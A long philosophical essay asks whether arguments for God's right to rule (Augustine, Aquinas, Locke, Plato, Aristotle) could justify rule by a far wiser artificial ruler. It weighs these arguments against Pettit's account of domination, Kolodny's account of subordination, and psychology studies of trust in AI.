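# Divine sovereignty as a precedent for legitimate rule by a superior artificial ruler

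## What is at stake in comparing rule by God with rule by AI?

Jews, Christians and Muslims have traditionally held that God has a supreme right to rule everything God has made, and answers to no one in doing so. This right is called divine sovereignty, and theologians and philosophers have argued for centuries about what it rests on. Their arguments also bear on whether an artificial intelligence far wiser than any human being could rightfully rule people.

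Many people who would find it humiliating to obey a human master have not felt that way about obeying God. Augustine, the North African bishop whose writings shaped Latin Christianity, described obedience to God in the language of slavery. According to a Christian Century review of Alimi's book *Slaves of God*, Augustine pictured God as a kindly *dominus*, or master, and the human being as a dependent *servus*, or slave. Romans used the same words for slave-owners and the people they owned. Augustine rejected the idea that some peoples are slaves by nature, but he held that everyone is a slave of God, because God made everyone and owns what God made.

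If Augustine and the many believers who agreed with him were right, living under a superior does not in itself degrade a person. Human masters must then be objectionable for some other reason, perhaps because they are cruel or because they are really no better than their slaves. A ruler with neither fault, even a machine, might be unobjectionable.

One could resist this conclusion by saying that the believers misjudged their own condition. People have also lived contentedly under human masters, and that did not make them free. Alimi calls Augustine's picture "benevolent domination". Alternatively, one could say that the believers were right, but for a reason that applies only to God. Choosing between these replies requires distinguishing the different things that "rule" can mean.

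### Authority, power and advice

Practical authority is the standing to put someone under an obligation by commanding them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) gives the example of a speed limit. When a government with authority sets a limit of 55 miles per hour, drivers acquire a duty to stay under 55 that they didn't have before. The duty comes from who issued the rule, not from the merits of the number, so it also binds a driver who is sure that 60 would be safe. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz added that a command from a real authority not only adds to a person's reasons for acting but replaces some of them. People who obey therefore stop acting, within limits, on their own view of the matter, which is why some suspect that authority degrades people.

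Power alone does not create a duty to obey. A passer-by threatened by a robber with a knife has a good reason to hand over a wallet, but no duty to do so, and would not wrong the robber by escaping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes mere power as working entirely through threats and offers.

Expert advice, such as a doctor's diagnosis, gives a person a reason to believe something. A patient who ignores a sound diagnosis may be foolish but hasn't disobeyed anyone.

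Advice and command are easiest to confuse when the adviser is much wiser. In *How does God relate to mature rational agents?*, Swan gives the example of parents with grown children. The parents may warn against a ruinous investment or a bad marriage, and they may be right, but they can no longer create a duty to be home by nine. Following the philosopher Mark Murphy, Swan argues that God's perfections could give everyone powerful reasons to do what God says without giving God the standing to oblige them by command. Murphy calls the claim about reasons the compliance thesis. Philosophers who agree that God exists and is perfect therefore still disagree about whether God has practical authority over everyone. Similarly, being right about every question of medicine and economic policy would make an AI system a very good doctor and economist, but would not by itself give it the standing to command.

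A ruler's power is legitimate when the ruler has a right to exercise it. A junta may keep order and collect taxes without having that right. The sociologist Max Weber instead used "legitimacy" to mean people's *belief* that their rulers have a right to rule. The difference matters here because a population might come to adore an artificial ruler, and that adoration would make it legitimate only in Weber's sense.

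Philosophers disagree about whether good results make a ruler legitimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) reports that some define legitimacy as a minimum standard of justice, in which case a ruler that treated everyone justly would already meet most of the requirements. Others, including Philip Pettit, distinguish legitimacy from justice and hold that a state can impose a perfectly just order and still be illegitimate because of how it imposes that order. On Pettit's view, an AI's achievements in office would not be enough to show that its rule was legitimate.

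Subjection means being under another's rule, whether or not that is wrong. Drivers, for example, are in subjection to traffic laws. The serious dispute is over what makes some subjection wrong, and there are two leading answers.

### Domination

Pettit is the best-known living defender of the republican tradition of thinking about freedom, which goes back to ancient Rome. In this tradition, the slave is the model of an unfree person, and remains unfree even if the master is indulgent.

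In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) builds his account of domination from single choices. An agent interferes with someone's choice by removing an option, replacing it with a worse one (for example, by attaching a penalty), deceiving the chooser about it, or credibly threatening any of these. An agent who can interfere more or less at will dominates the chooser, even without interfering. In Pettit's example, an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about politics dominates her even while letting her speak, because she speaks only with the employer's permission.

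Some exposure of this kind is minor, but Pettit finds domination clearly objectionable when it reaches what he calls the basic liberties, which are the choices that matter for living well in a given society, such as managing one's own affairs, associating with others, moving house or making contracts. People are sufficiently protected when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, a standard Pettit calls the eyeball test.

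Critics have objected that the idea is too broad. Almost anyone's neighbours could in principle band together against them, which would seem to mean that everybody dominates everybody. Pettit replies that an agent dominates someone only if it already exists and is able to interfere with them. If such an agent merely might come to exist, there is a risk of domination but not yet domination. The same distinction applies to machines. An AI that already has the final say over people's basic liberties dominates them now, however gently it behaves, while an AI that might one day seize that position poses only a risk of domination.

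Pettit's remedy is to check power through laws that protect citizens from one another and popular control over the state that makes those laws. A better-tempered master does not help, because he keeps the same power. A ruler who answers to nobody is unchecked by definition, which is why some philosophers think that even a perfectly good God would dominate people.

### Subordination

Niko Kolodny, a philosopher at Berkeley, thinks republicans have misdescribed what people object to. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), he argues that each person has a claim against subordination, which means being set beneath another person in a social hierarchy. He calls this a "relation of inferiority".

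His case for it is cumulative. Kolodny's short summary, *The Pecking Order* (2024), lists familiar convictions, including that officials should not be corrupt, that discrimination is wrong and that citizens should have an equal say. He argues that neither the fair sharing of goods nor the protection of natural rights can fully explain them. Kolodny's paper *Is there an Objection to Workplace Hierarchy?* gives an example. A boss has sufficient business reason to fire an employee and also sufficient reason to keep him, so firing him outright would not wrong him. Instead, the boss tells him to wash the boss's car or be fired. If anything, the employee is better off, since he has an extra way to keep his job, yet the boss has plainly wronged him. Kolodny's explanation is that the boss has used the job to make the employee an inferior.

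He explains people's complaint against the state in the same way. Even an ideally just state would provoke this complaint, because the state, "when the robes and badges are stripped away", is other people with final and inescapable power over everyone else.

Sharp (2023), in *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?*, complains that Kolodny never says which human interest the claim against inferiority protects. Wilson (2024), in a review of *The Pecking Order*, finds the answer in Kolodny's method, which shows that people already care about hierarchy, whether or not anything deeper explains why. That is a fair defence of the claim in ordinary politics, but it helps less with unfamiliar rulers, because it is hard to say how far the claim extends without knowing what it protects.

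### Where the two accounts part

Pettit's 2026 paper is a reply to Kolodny, and it sets out three differences between domination and subordination.

The first concerns where the trouble comes from. Only a power to interfere can dominate. A person can be subordinate in that way too, but also by having less power than others over third parties, or by receiving less respect and courtesy than others for no good reason. (Kolodny counts authority among the sources as well, though he means the bare ability to get commands obeyed, and not the standing to create duties.)

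The second difference is that the people involved must be aware of subordination, but not of domination. Someone may learn years later that a stranger had the power to ruin them, and conclude that they were less free than they supposed. Subordination requires that the stronger party exercise the power or welcome having it, or that the weaker party submit to it. Pettit concludes that if Torvald, the husband in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, is wholly well-meaning and even regrets his legal power over his wife, Nora, then she is no longer subordinate to him, although he still dominates her. This conclusion seems slightly hasty. Kolodny lists gratitude for the mild use or non-use of power as a form of submission, so a thankful Nora would still be submitting. Believers who thank God for mercy seem to be doing something very similar.

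The third difference is that domination is clearly bad when it touches the basic liberties, whereas subordination is clearly bad when nothing tempers the inequality. An inequality is less serious if it is brief, covers few matters, is easy to escape, or exists within a relationship of equals. Officials can temper their power further by using it only for impersonal reasons and by giving those they rule an equal influence over it.

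Kolodny also holds that one party can be inferior to another only if both are individual, natural persons. He thinks it a "category mistake" to rank a human being above or below Indonesia, Procter & Gamble or a force of nature. Domination has no such restriction. Pettit reports that Kolodny accepts that a collective or "artificial" person, an old legal and philosophical term for bodies such as companies and states, could dominate someone. Kolodny was not writing about machines or God, but if his condition holds as he states it, neither an AI nor God could subordinate anyone, though either could dominate.

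### The two rulers

The comparison here is with the God of classical theism, the view that God is all-powerful, all-knowing, perfectly good and dependent on nothing. Theologians call this last attribute self-sufficiency, or aseity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Freedom* adds that such a God exists necessarily, and creates and sustains everything else that exists. These descriptions of God do not by themselves establish a right to rule, which arguments for divine sovereignty try to derive from them.

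The superior artificial ruler is an imagined AI, much wiser than any human and well disposed to people, that has final authority over public decisions and is not a cover for human rulers. No such system exists. Each part of the description rules out an easy objection. A foolish or hostile AI would be a bad ruler for ordinary reasons that don't depend on theology. An AI whose decisions a parliament could overturn would be an adviser. If a company or a cabinet could quietly direct the AI, the public would be ruled by that company or cabinet, and Kolodny's remark about robes and badges would apply in full.

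It is just as important that this AI is not all-knowing or all-powerful, did not create the human race, and needs electricity. Luck (2025), in *Freedom, AI and God*, has already compared the two rulers and suggests that domination by a friendly super-AI might not be so bad.

The question has also become practical. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that AI developers limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, though they did not say what the first limit should be or who would enforce it. Such a commitment assumes that people would lose something by handing control to a wiser and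 kinder ruler, but believers have long denied that they lose anything by being under God's control.

### How to test the precedent

Each ground that theologians have offered for God's rule raises two questions: whether it would give a being like the God of classical theism a right to rule, and whether the same ground could apply to an AI. Neither requires settling whether God exists, so an atheist can ask, for example, whether a creator would own its creatures.

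A ground for authority that fails even for God will rarely succeed for an AI. Consent may be an exception, since people could actually vote on whether an AI should rule. A ground that holds for God may still be unavailable to an AI, which did not create humankind. The hard cases involve qualities that an AI could have in part. An AI might be far wiser than any person without being all-knowing. Whether that wisdom would justify its rule depends on whether the argument for God's rule requires perfect wisdom or only a large enough advantage over humans.

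## Is it less degrading to obey a being of a higher kind than to obey an equal?

People complain "Who are you to tell me what to do?" to their equals, but it would be odd to say this to a god. The idea that a ruler of a higher kind doesn't degrade its subjects is older than Christianity, and an early version appears in Plato's *Laws* (trans. R. G. Bury, 1926).

In that dialogue, an Athenian discussing how to govern a new city tells a story about the age of Kronos, the god who ruled before Zeus. Kronos knew that no human being could have unaccountable control of human affairs without becoming arrogant and unjust, so he put people under daemons, spirits ranking between gods and humans. The Athenian says that people likewise rule their livestock themselves, rather than putting oxen in charge of oxen or goats in charge of goats, because humans belong to a nobler race. The daemons gave people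 peace, order and justice, and both sides were comfortable with the arrangement.

The story prefers daemons for two reasons, that unchecked power corrupts human beings and that a nobler race is fit to rule a lesser one. Only the second reason concerns rank, and the Athenian bases his practical advice mostly on the first. Cities no longer have daemons to rule them, so he tells them to obey reason, the immortal element in human beings, and to call what reason arranges law. A little later he calls magistrates the servants of the laws and predicts ruin for any city whose officials stand above the laws. Someone who favours rule by AI could reply that Plato turned to law only because daemons were no longer available. If a machine could hold unaccountable power without becoming arrogant, cities would have less need for law as a substitute.

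Plato's *Statesman*, in Harold North Fowler's 1925 translation, treats the same myth more critically. A visitor and a young man have defined statesmanship as the art of herding human beings, but the visitor finds a problem with this definition. Nobody disputes a cowherd's claim to look after the cows, because the cowherd is also their doctor, matchmaker, midwife and musician. But merchants, farmers, trainers and doctors could all claim to look after the human herd, and its rulers too.

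The visitor looks for the mistake by describing a universe that turns one way while a god guides it and the other way when he lets go. In the age of Kronos, a god was the shepherd of human beings. People came up out of the earth and had no cities or families. Fruit grew without farming, and the weather was mild enough to sleep outdoors. In the present age, the god has let go and people have to look after themselves. Describing a statesman as a shepherd was therefore a "very great error", because the shepherd was a god, while statesmen are much like their subjects in nature and education.

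Plato doesn't suggest that being herded degraded anyone. The visitor does ask, though, whether the people of that age were happier than people now. He says they were far happier if they used their leisure to learn from one another and from the animals, with whom they could talk, and he implies that they were not if they merely ate, drank and gossiped. Nobody is left to report how they spent their time, and the same doubt about happiness would apply to people whom a wise machine relieved of all their public business.

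In Benjamin Jowett's translation, Plato separates the divine shepherd from the human manager, then divides human management into voluntary and compulsory to tell a king from a tyrant. He applies this test only to human rulers. Nobody seems to have asked the people of the golden age whether they wanted a divine shepherd, just as nobody asks cows whether they want a cowherd. Being of a higher kind apparently excuses a ruler from needing willing subjects, though Plato doesn't explain why.

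### Aristotle and Locke on rank

In Book III of the *Politics*, Aristotle considers someone whose virtue and political ability are so far beyond everyone else's that this person would be like a god among men. Treating such a person as an equal would be unjust, and laws would not bind them, because laws are for people of roughly equal ability. Greek democracies sometimes banished citizens who became too prominent, but Aristotle thinks banishing this one would be wrong. It would be equally wrong for the citizens to rule such a person, like claiming to rule over Zeus. The only remaining course is for everyone to obey gladly and make the person king for life.

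Aristotle's exceptional man is closer to the case of AI than Plato's myth is, because he differs from his neighbours only in degree. Aristotle thinks that a large enough difference in degree changes what people owe each other. In Book VII of the *Politics*, however, he says that permanent rulers would be best if they surpassed their subjects as obviously as gods and heroes surpass human beings. Because such people are hard to find, he concludes that citizens should take turns ruling.

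The argument that a large enough gap between beings entitles the superior one to rule is also dangerous, because it gives people who want to rule a motive to claim that such gaps exist. In Book I of the *Politics*, Aristotle defends slavery by claiming that some people fall as far short of others as animals fall short of humans.

Under John Locke's argument in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), Aristotle's exceptional man would have no right to rule. In section 4, Locke says that creatures of the same species and rank, born to the same natural advantages and with the same faculties, should be equal, and none should be subject to another. The only exception is if God, as lord and master of them all, sets one above the rest by a clear declaration. Locke was arguing against Robert Filmer, who had traced the authority of kings to a grant from God to Adam, and he denied that God had made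 any such grant. In section 54, he concedes that age, virtue and merit can put some people above others, but he denies that they give anyone jurisdiction over another person.

Locke's principle that creatures of the same species and rank have no natural authority over each other rules out natural masters among human beings. It doesn't threaten God's authority, because God is not of the same species or rank as anyone. An AI might also fall outside the principle, since it would be neither human nor born. But that wouldn't give it authority over people, because the principle doesn't say that creatures of higher rank may rule lower ones. Rank carries authority only within a system that attaches authority to it, which is why a colonel in the French army can't give orders to a Japanese private.

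For Locke, God supplies that order. He derives even people's right to use animals from God's purposes, not simply from people's greater intelligence. In his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, he says there are probably more species of intelligent creatures above humans than of material creatures below them, but in the *Second Treatise* he gives none of these higher creatures a right to govern people. An AI could be as far above humans as Locke's angels and still have no right to govern them. A follower of Locke would want to see a clear declaration from God appointing the AI, which nobody has produced.

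### Can a machine make anyone its inferior?

Locke's account of equality depends on God and on a ranking of species. Niko Kolodny reaches a partly similar position without relying on either, by holding that only natural persons can subordinate one another.

Pettit reports two considerations that bear on this condition, besides the difficulty of ranking a person against a collective body. The first is that subordination arises only between parties who interact in a genuine relationship. The second is that Kolodny traces the human dislike of inferiority to the pecking orders of other social animals, which symbols and self-consciousness have since transformed.

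These reasons fit an AI less well than they fit a company or a country. People don't converse with a country, but a superior artificial ruler might talk to every citizen, remember their previous requests, turn some of them down and receive their thanks or apologies. Their dealings with it would be much more like a relationship. On the other hand, one party can be inferior to another in the sense of receiving less respect only if both belong to the same group. It isn't clear that people and an AI would belong to any such group, and that may depend on how people come to treat the AI.

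The point about pecking orders is weaker, because the origin of a dislike doesn't settle what people are entitled to object to. Hens rank themselves against other hens and not against the farmer. Perhaps the human dislike of inferiority likewise arose only in response to other humans, but people could still be entitled to object to obeying a being of a higher kind.

A better defence of the condition would identify the interest that people have in not being inferior. Sharp criticises Kolodny for not naming this interest, and tentatively mentions two possibilities. One is that hierarchies inevitably damage people's agency and chances of a flourishing life. If so, an AI that did the same damage would be as objectionable as a human master, and there would be no good reason to limit the complaint to natural persons. The other is that hierarchies violate the respect due to agents. If so, it matters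 whether an AI could respect or disrespect anyone, or only produce polite or rude sentences.

Even if Kolodny's condition holds, it doesn't rule out every complaint against an AI ruler. As Pettit notes, Kolodny accepts that there may be something objectionable about "being subject to alien power", whether or not the power belongs to a person, but thinks that people object more strongly and more obviously to being subordinated. A citizen ruled by an AI could therefore not complain of being its inferior, but could still complain that an alien power had the final say over the citizen's life.

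The change of name would matter a lot within Kolodny's own theory, though. His complaint against the state is that it puts people under other people, and Sharp explains that this complaint would apply even to a state that never used force. If a machine replaced those other people, most of the complaint would disappear. Replacing an imperfect parliament with a machine that answered to nobody would then be an improvement in this respect. That seems hard to believe, and it suggests either that the condition is too narrow or that alien power is more serious than Kolodny allows.

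The condition also implies that people can't be God's inferiors, which is equally strange. This would explain why Augustine and other believers didn't feel degraded, but it contradicts their own belief that God was above them in every respect.

### The Eloi and the Morlocks

Toni Alimi, who called Augustine's picture of God benevolent domination, has tested the appeal to higher status more directly, beginning with a case that favours it. Researchers infect laboratory rats with diseases, give them electric shocks and isolate them, although rats are very social. Most people would call this torture if the victims were human. One explanation of why it might be acceptable is that humans have a higher status than rats, and the permission seems to grow with the gap. People think they may do things to fruit flies that they may not do to rats, and things to rats that they may not do to other primates.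 God is further above people than people are above any animal, so on this view God would be entitled to treat them in ways that no human could. In the Book of Job, Job's friend Bildad compares humans before God to maggots and worms.

Alimi replies with an example adapted from H. G. Wells's novel *The Time Machine*. A million years from now, humanity has divided into two species. The Eloi are beautiful, virtuous, intelligent and gentle, while the Morlocks are ugly, vicious, stupid and brutish. (In the novel, the Eloi are feeble and the Morlocks eat them.) The Morlocks can still recognise and complain about being harmed or dominated. Alimi thinks it would be unjust for the Eloi to enslave them, and concludes that higher status does not justify mastery.

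Locke's section 4 would not protect the Morlocks, since they and the Eloi are different species. Their ability to recognise a wrong and object to it seems to protect them, and they would keep it however far the Eloi rose above them. The example therefore counts against AI rule as well, because people could still object to how a machine treated them, however intelligent it was.

The example has two weaknesses. Slavery usually involves ownership, sale and forced labour as well as being ruled, so someone might deny that the Eloi may own the Morlocks but accept that they may govern them, particularly if the Morlocks are as vicious as Alimi supposes. It is also hard to imagine the Eloi as slaveholders and still believe they are noble. Readers may be reacting to that contradiction, in which case their verdict shows little about superiors who really are good.

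A theist can also reply that God, unlike the Eloi, can't be ranked on a common scale with those who obey. The Eloi are cleverer and better looking than the Morlocks by standards that apply to both, but classical theists don't think of God as the highest member of a series. Thomas Aquinas denied that God belongs to any genus, and the philosopher Peter Geach wrote that no creature can compete with God in power, even unsuccessfully. On this view, a human being who obeys God has not lost a comparison with him, as a Morlock who obeys the Eloi has with them.

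This may help explain why believers don't find it humiliating to obey God. Humiliation usually involves a comparison, and few people mind being smaller than the sky. But a theist who makes this reply can't also use the argument from rats. That argument moves from a small gap to a bigger one and then to the biggest, so it works only if God is on the scale. If God is on the scale, the theist has to explain why the Morlocks' case is different.

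A difference in kind also does not establish a right to rule. Gravity differs in kind from people, and nobody thinks it has authority over them. The theist would have to base God's authority on something more specific than God's higher status, such as having created people or being perfectly good.

An AI falls on the same side as the Eloi. It would be superior because it did better than people at things people also do, such as diagnosing diseases or predicting the effects of a tax. Researchers already compare people and machines by giving them the same tests. An AI that came first in all of them, by any margin, would be at the top of a scale that also includes people.

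Luck compares God with a friendly super-AI and requires only that God have at least as much power, knowledge and goodness as the AI. This keeps the comparison simple, but it also measures God and the AI on the same scale. That fits a God who is a supremely great person better than the God of Aquinas, who does not simply have more of what creatures have.

An AI does, in a sense, differ from people in kind. It has no parents, engineers can copy it, and it might have no experiences at all. But the argument requires a higher being, and an AI could be strange in all these ways without being higher than people.

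Some people are willing to accept the lower place anyway. Luck quotes Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak as saying that people want to be "the family pet" and be taken care of all the time. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, whose argument Luck is answering, objects that even a friendly superintelligence would effectively keep people as pets, because they could not relate to it as equals. A pet is in much the same position as Plato's cattle, though it lives more comfortably. The comparison is uncomfortable because people, like the Morlocks and unlike cats, can object to the position itself.

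### Do people already think of AI as a higher being?

Psychologists have studied whether people associate AI with gods, and whether religious thoughts make them more willing to follow it. In *God-like robots*, Spatola and Urbanska (2020) asked 76 psychology students at a French university about gods, AI, robots, humans and animals, using questions from a scale of attitudes toward God, such as whether they could trust each entity to protect them and whether they could see it as bad. The students' attitudes to AI and robots were very similar, and closer to their attitudes to gods than to their attitudes to humans. Their attitudes to machines and gods were alike mostly in anger and disappointment. The effect size (partial eta squared) was 0.43 for negative attitudes and 0.07 for positive ones.

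In a second experiment, 49 people in France had to decide quickly whether strings of letters were real words. Just before each string, they briefly saw a phrase referring to divine, artificial or natural entities, or a control phrase. After the divine phrase, they recognised religious words in 603 milliseconds on average and neutral words in 662. After the artificial phrase, the times were 593 and 652 milliseconds, the same 59-millisecond advantage for religious words. The natural and control phrases made no reliable difference.

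Both samples were small, and the students in the first study knew little about AI. Spatola and Urbanska also suggest that people may simply be sorting things into those like them and those unlike them, and so group gods with robots because neither is human. In that case, the results would show that people see machines as different, but not that they see them as higher.

*Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making* (Karataş and Cutright, 2023) reports eight preregistered experiments with 2,462 participants. People thinking about God were more willing to consider an AI's recommendations on such things as food, mutual funds and dental procedures. The Fuqua School of Business's *Research Suggests Thinking About God Makes People More Likely to Trust AI* describes some of the methods. In one experiment, participants wrote about what God meant to them.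 In another, patients in a dentist's waiting room heard either music that evoked God or secular music. People generally prefer human advice, and thoughts of God weakened this preference without reversing it.

Karataş and Cutright suggested that thinking about God makes people feel small, which reminds them that humans are fallible and so makes human advice less attractive. They also reported supporting data on the use of automated financial advisers by 53,563 people in 21 countries. If this were right, it would fit Plato's story rather well. People would be turning to a different kind of adviser because they had noticed the weaknesses of their own kind.

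Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024), in *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, repeated the five online experiments. They found the evidence for the main effect less compelling than the original paper had suggested, and the effect was not statistically different from zero. FORRT's catalogue of replications, in its entry on *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, lists correlations of 0.03 for Study 1, 0.02 for Study 2a, 0.03 for Study 2b and 0.00 for Study 3. Moore and colleagues did not repeat the other three experiments, and they could not say why their results differed.

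Karataş and Cutright (2024), in *Reply to Moore et al*, propose that the effect depends on how well participants follow the instructions and on what they already think of AI. Even if they are right, the effect is more limited than it first appeared. Before the replication came out, Luck had cited the original finding as one reason for comparing AI with God.

*How Thinking About God Transforms Self Recognition and AI Preferences* reports two experiments in Japan, with 168 and 120 participants, that also cast doubt on the explanation. People who wrote about God felt smaller than people who wrote about their daily activities, but they did not think worse of human beings or change their preferences about AI, which the researchers measured with AI-generated art and investment decisions.

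Surveys of religious people's attitudes to AI have had mixed results. Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026), in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, ran two preregistered studies with 695 Americans and found that more religious people sought moral advice from chatbots more often. The main reason seemed to be that they sought moral advice more often from many sources, although they were also somewhat more likely to regard chatbots as moral authorities. *God or the Machine?* (2026) found that more religious people were more anxious about AI in a nationally representative sample of 1,021 Chileans, and had more negative attitudes to it in a sample of 411 religious Americans. These results may be compatible, since someone can worry about AI's effects on the world and still ask a chatbot for moral advice.

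None of these studies measured whether people would obey an AI. Accepting a recommendation for a mutual fund did not oblige participants to buy it. Zheng and colleagues did ask about authority, but only whether chatbots are "trusted authorities to give moral advice", which concerns their reliability as advisers rather than their standing to command.

Even if a survey found that most people were willing to obey an AI, it would show at most that the AI was legitimate in Weber's sense. If the Eloi raised the Morlocks to admire them, the Morlocks might stop complaining, but they would still be slaves. If Kolodny is wrong that people can be inferior only to other natural persons, then people's gratitude to an AI ruler would be a form of submission and a sign that it had made them its inferiors.

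## Why did Augustine and Aquinas hold that serving God was no loss of freedom?

Early Christians, many of whom owned slaves or were slaves, called themselves slaves of God. Bonar (2025) explains in *Why were ancient Christians enslaved to God?* that gods such as Apollo, Zeus and Cybele legally owned slaves in the ancient Mediterranean, so the expression was less of a metaphor than it sounds now. Paul told the Christians of Corinth, slave and free alike, that they had been "bought for a price" and no longer belonged to themselves. The Greek word for "Lord", *kurios*, also meant a slave-owner. The *Shepherd of Hermas*, a very popular Christian book from around the year 100, treated the qualities of a useful and loyal slave as forms of piety. In it, God sends the holy spirit into believers' bodies to watch what they feel and do.

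People in different positions used this language. *Slaves of the Gods or Enslaved to the Gods?* contrasts legal slaves, who lived under constant surveillance and lacked autonomy, with free worshippers, who seem to have gained a claim to autonomy by calling themselves slaves of a god. It is therefore worth asking whether believers who report that serving God did not degrade them had ever served anyone else.

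Paul was writing about believers. In *How Many Slaves Does God Have?* (2025), Toni Alimi traces the broader claim that everyone is God's slave, and finds no clear warrant for it in scripture. One of the first Christians to hold it was Lactantius, a North African writer born in the third century. Alimi thinks the claim was plausible because Romans thought of their emperor as both *dominus* (master) and *paterfamilias* (head of the household), and because Christians were arguing against the worship of many gods. Lactantius wrote that people must serve God as a master and obey God as a father, two roles that one man already combined in a Roman household.

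If Alimi is right, later writers set God apart from human rulers using an idea that came partly from the picture of a human ruler. The idea could still be true, but its origin is a reason to check that the arguments for it don't assume that somebody must be emperor.

Lactantius also thought that to worship something is to be its slave. Toni Alimi's *Slaves of God* (2024) explains how Augustine used this theory against Roman religion. He argued that ordinary Romans boasted of their liberty while serving false and abusive gods, and that the Roman elite tried to make the gods serve them. On this theory, everyone who worships has a master and can choose only whether to serve a good or bad one.

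### Augustine's case

In *The City of God*, Augustine reads Genesis as giving rational creatures dominion over irrational ones, but not over each other. He thinks this is why the first righteous men were shepherds rather than kings. In his account, slavery came later, as a punishment for sin. The Bible doesn't use the word "slave" until Noah condemns his son's wrongdoing with it. Augustine also mentions a derivation of the Latin *servus* (slave) from *servare* (to preserve), because victors in war sometimes spared captives they could have killed. Without sin, he argues, there would have been no wars and so no captives. He concludes that nobody is by nature the slave of another human being.

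That conclusion does not rule out God's mastery, because God is not one rational creature among others, or even most human mastery. Wells (2025), in *Religious Studies Departmental Colloquium*, reports a talk in which Alimi argued that Augustine rejected only one of four ideas about natural slavery, the idea that God originally made some people fit to be slaves of others. Augustine accepted that everyone is a slave to God and that people's sinful nature makes them slaves to sin. According to Alimi, he also accepted that this nature makes some people fit to be slaves of others, whatever they have done. If masters would not free their slaves, Augustine advised the slaves to serve with love, which would make their slavery "in some sort free".

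The abolitionist David Walker argued that owning people is inherently wrong because everyone is a slave to God. Alimi argues that Augustine used the same premise to justify owning people. The premise therefore doesn't settle whether slavery is wrong without further claims about what God permits.

Augustine next argues that self-control depends on serving God. He starts from a defence of Roman rule over the provinces in a dialogue by Cicero. According to this defence, servitude can benefit provincials because it stops lawless men from doing harm and improves people who grew worse when they were free. The supporting example is that God rules human beings, the soul rules the body, and reason rules the passions. Augustine accepts the example and adds that the soul controls the body rightly only when it serves God, and that reason must be subject to God to govern the passions properly.

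In Augustine's view, a mind that has deserted God loses its proper authority over its own desires, much as an officer who deserts loses authority over the troops. Such a person may answer to no other human being and still be ruled by greed or lust. Augustine says it is happier to be the slave of a man than of a lust, and he counts the lust for ruling others among the most ruthless. If he is right, people don't become independent by refusing to serve God.

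Many people who worship nothing keep their tempers and pay their debts, so they seem to be counterexamples to Augustine's claim that those who do not serve God are slaves to their desires. He answers in a chapter headed *That Where There is No True Religion There are No True Virtues* that such apparent virtues are really vices when they have no reference to God. Few people outside his religion will accept that, and without it he has shown at most that some people are slaves to their desires.

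Augustine has another argument that depends less on this. He says that human minds make mistakes, so even the search for knowledge can be a trap unless a person has a divine master "whom he may obey without misgiving" and who helps in a way that preserves the person's freedom. A person can obey without misgiving only if the master cannot be wrong or mean harm. An AI that was right about public policy 99 times in 100 would be well worth consulting, but its subjects ought to have some misgivings about each order, since they couldn't tell in advance which orders were mistaken.

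In the same chapter Augustine describes good rule in a household. The husband, the parents and the masters care for the others, who obey, but in a just man's family "even those who rule serve those whom they seem to command". They rule out of duty and mercy, not love of power. The idea is attractive, but Augustine applies it to men who owned slaves, so evidently a ruler can serve his subjects, in Augustine's sense, and still keep them as property. In a later chapter of *City of God*, he says that the righteous fathers of the Bible distinguished between slaves and sons in worldly matters but looked after both with equal love in matters of worship.

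Unlike even the best householder, God gains nothing from being served. Augustine says it would be foolish to think God needs what people offer, just as nobody benefits a fountain by drinking from it or the light by seeing. He explains the animal sacrifices of the Old Testament as signs of what God wanted from people, such as mercy and a contrite heart, and says that even these benefit the worshipper and not God. In the New Advent translation of the *Confessions*, he tells God that he does not serve him as though God were tired from working or would have less power without his help.

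Augustine develops the idea in *De doctrina christiana*, a handbook on interpreting the Bible. He divides the things people love into those they enjoy for their own sake and those they use for something else. God can't enjoy people, since that would mean needing some good from them, so he must use them. That sounds like what a slave-owner does, but Augustine replies in the next chapter that God uses people only for their own advantage. When human beings take pity on someone, they act for that person's benefit but also gain something themselves, because God rewards mercy, whereas nobody rewards God.

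### Aquinas on ruling slaves and ruling the free

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century Dominican theologian, sharpened the idea that good rulers serve their subjects. In *Summa Theologiae*, he asks whether anyone would have ruled anyone else if human beings had never sinned. Augustine's remarks on Genesis suggest that no one would have. Subjection also seems opposed to liberty, which innocent people would not have lacked.

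Aquinas distinguishes two meanings of "master". A free person is at his own disposal, while a slave is "ordered to another". A slave's master directs him for the master's own use. Someone who governs free people is also a master in a looser sense, but he directs them toward their own welfare or the common good.

Aquinas thinks that ruling people as slaves necessarily hurts them, because everyone wants their own good and is grieved to give up to another what ought to be theirs. He therefore holds that nobody would have been ruled this way in the state of innocence, before the Fall. But he thinks innocent people would still have had governors, because people living together want many different things and somebody has to look after the good they share. He also thinks it would have been unfitting for one person to surpass the others in knowledge and virtue unless those gifts benefited the others.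 This second reason seems to show only that gifted people have a duty to help, which they could do without governing anyone.

Aquinas draws this distinction for human rulers, but combined with Augustine's fountain it yields a short argument about God:

- To rule people as slaves is to direct them to the master's own use.
- A master can do this only if the master stands to gain something from them.
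- A self-sufficient God needs nothing and can gain nothing.
- God therefore cannot rule people as slaves.

The argument is valid and, for a classical theist, the premises are hard to deny. Aquinas goes further in another work, quoting the Persian philosopher Avicenna as saying that only God is properly called generous, since every other agent gains something by what it does. Kolodny's boss, who threatened to fire an employee unless he washed the boss's car, needed the car washed, but God has no comparable need.

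The word "use" raises a difficulty, however, because Aquinas describes a slave both as someone ordered to another and as someone the master puts to use. Among human beings these go together, because owners keep slaves for profit or comfort. God can't profit from people, but Aquinas does think that people are ordered to God as the end for which they exist, so they still seem to fit the first part of his description of a slave.

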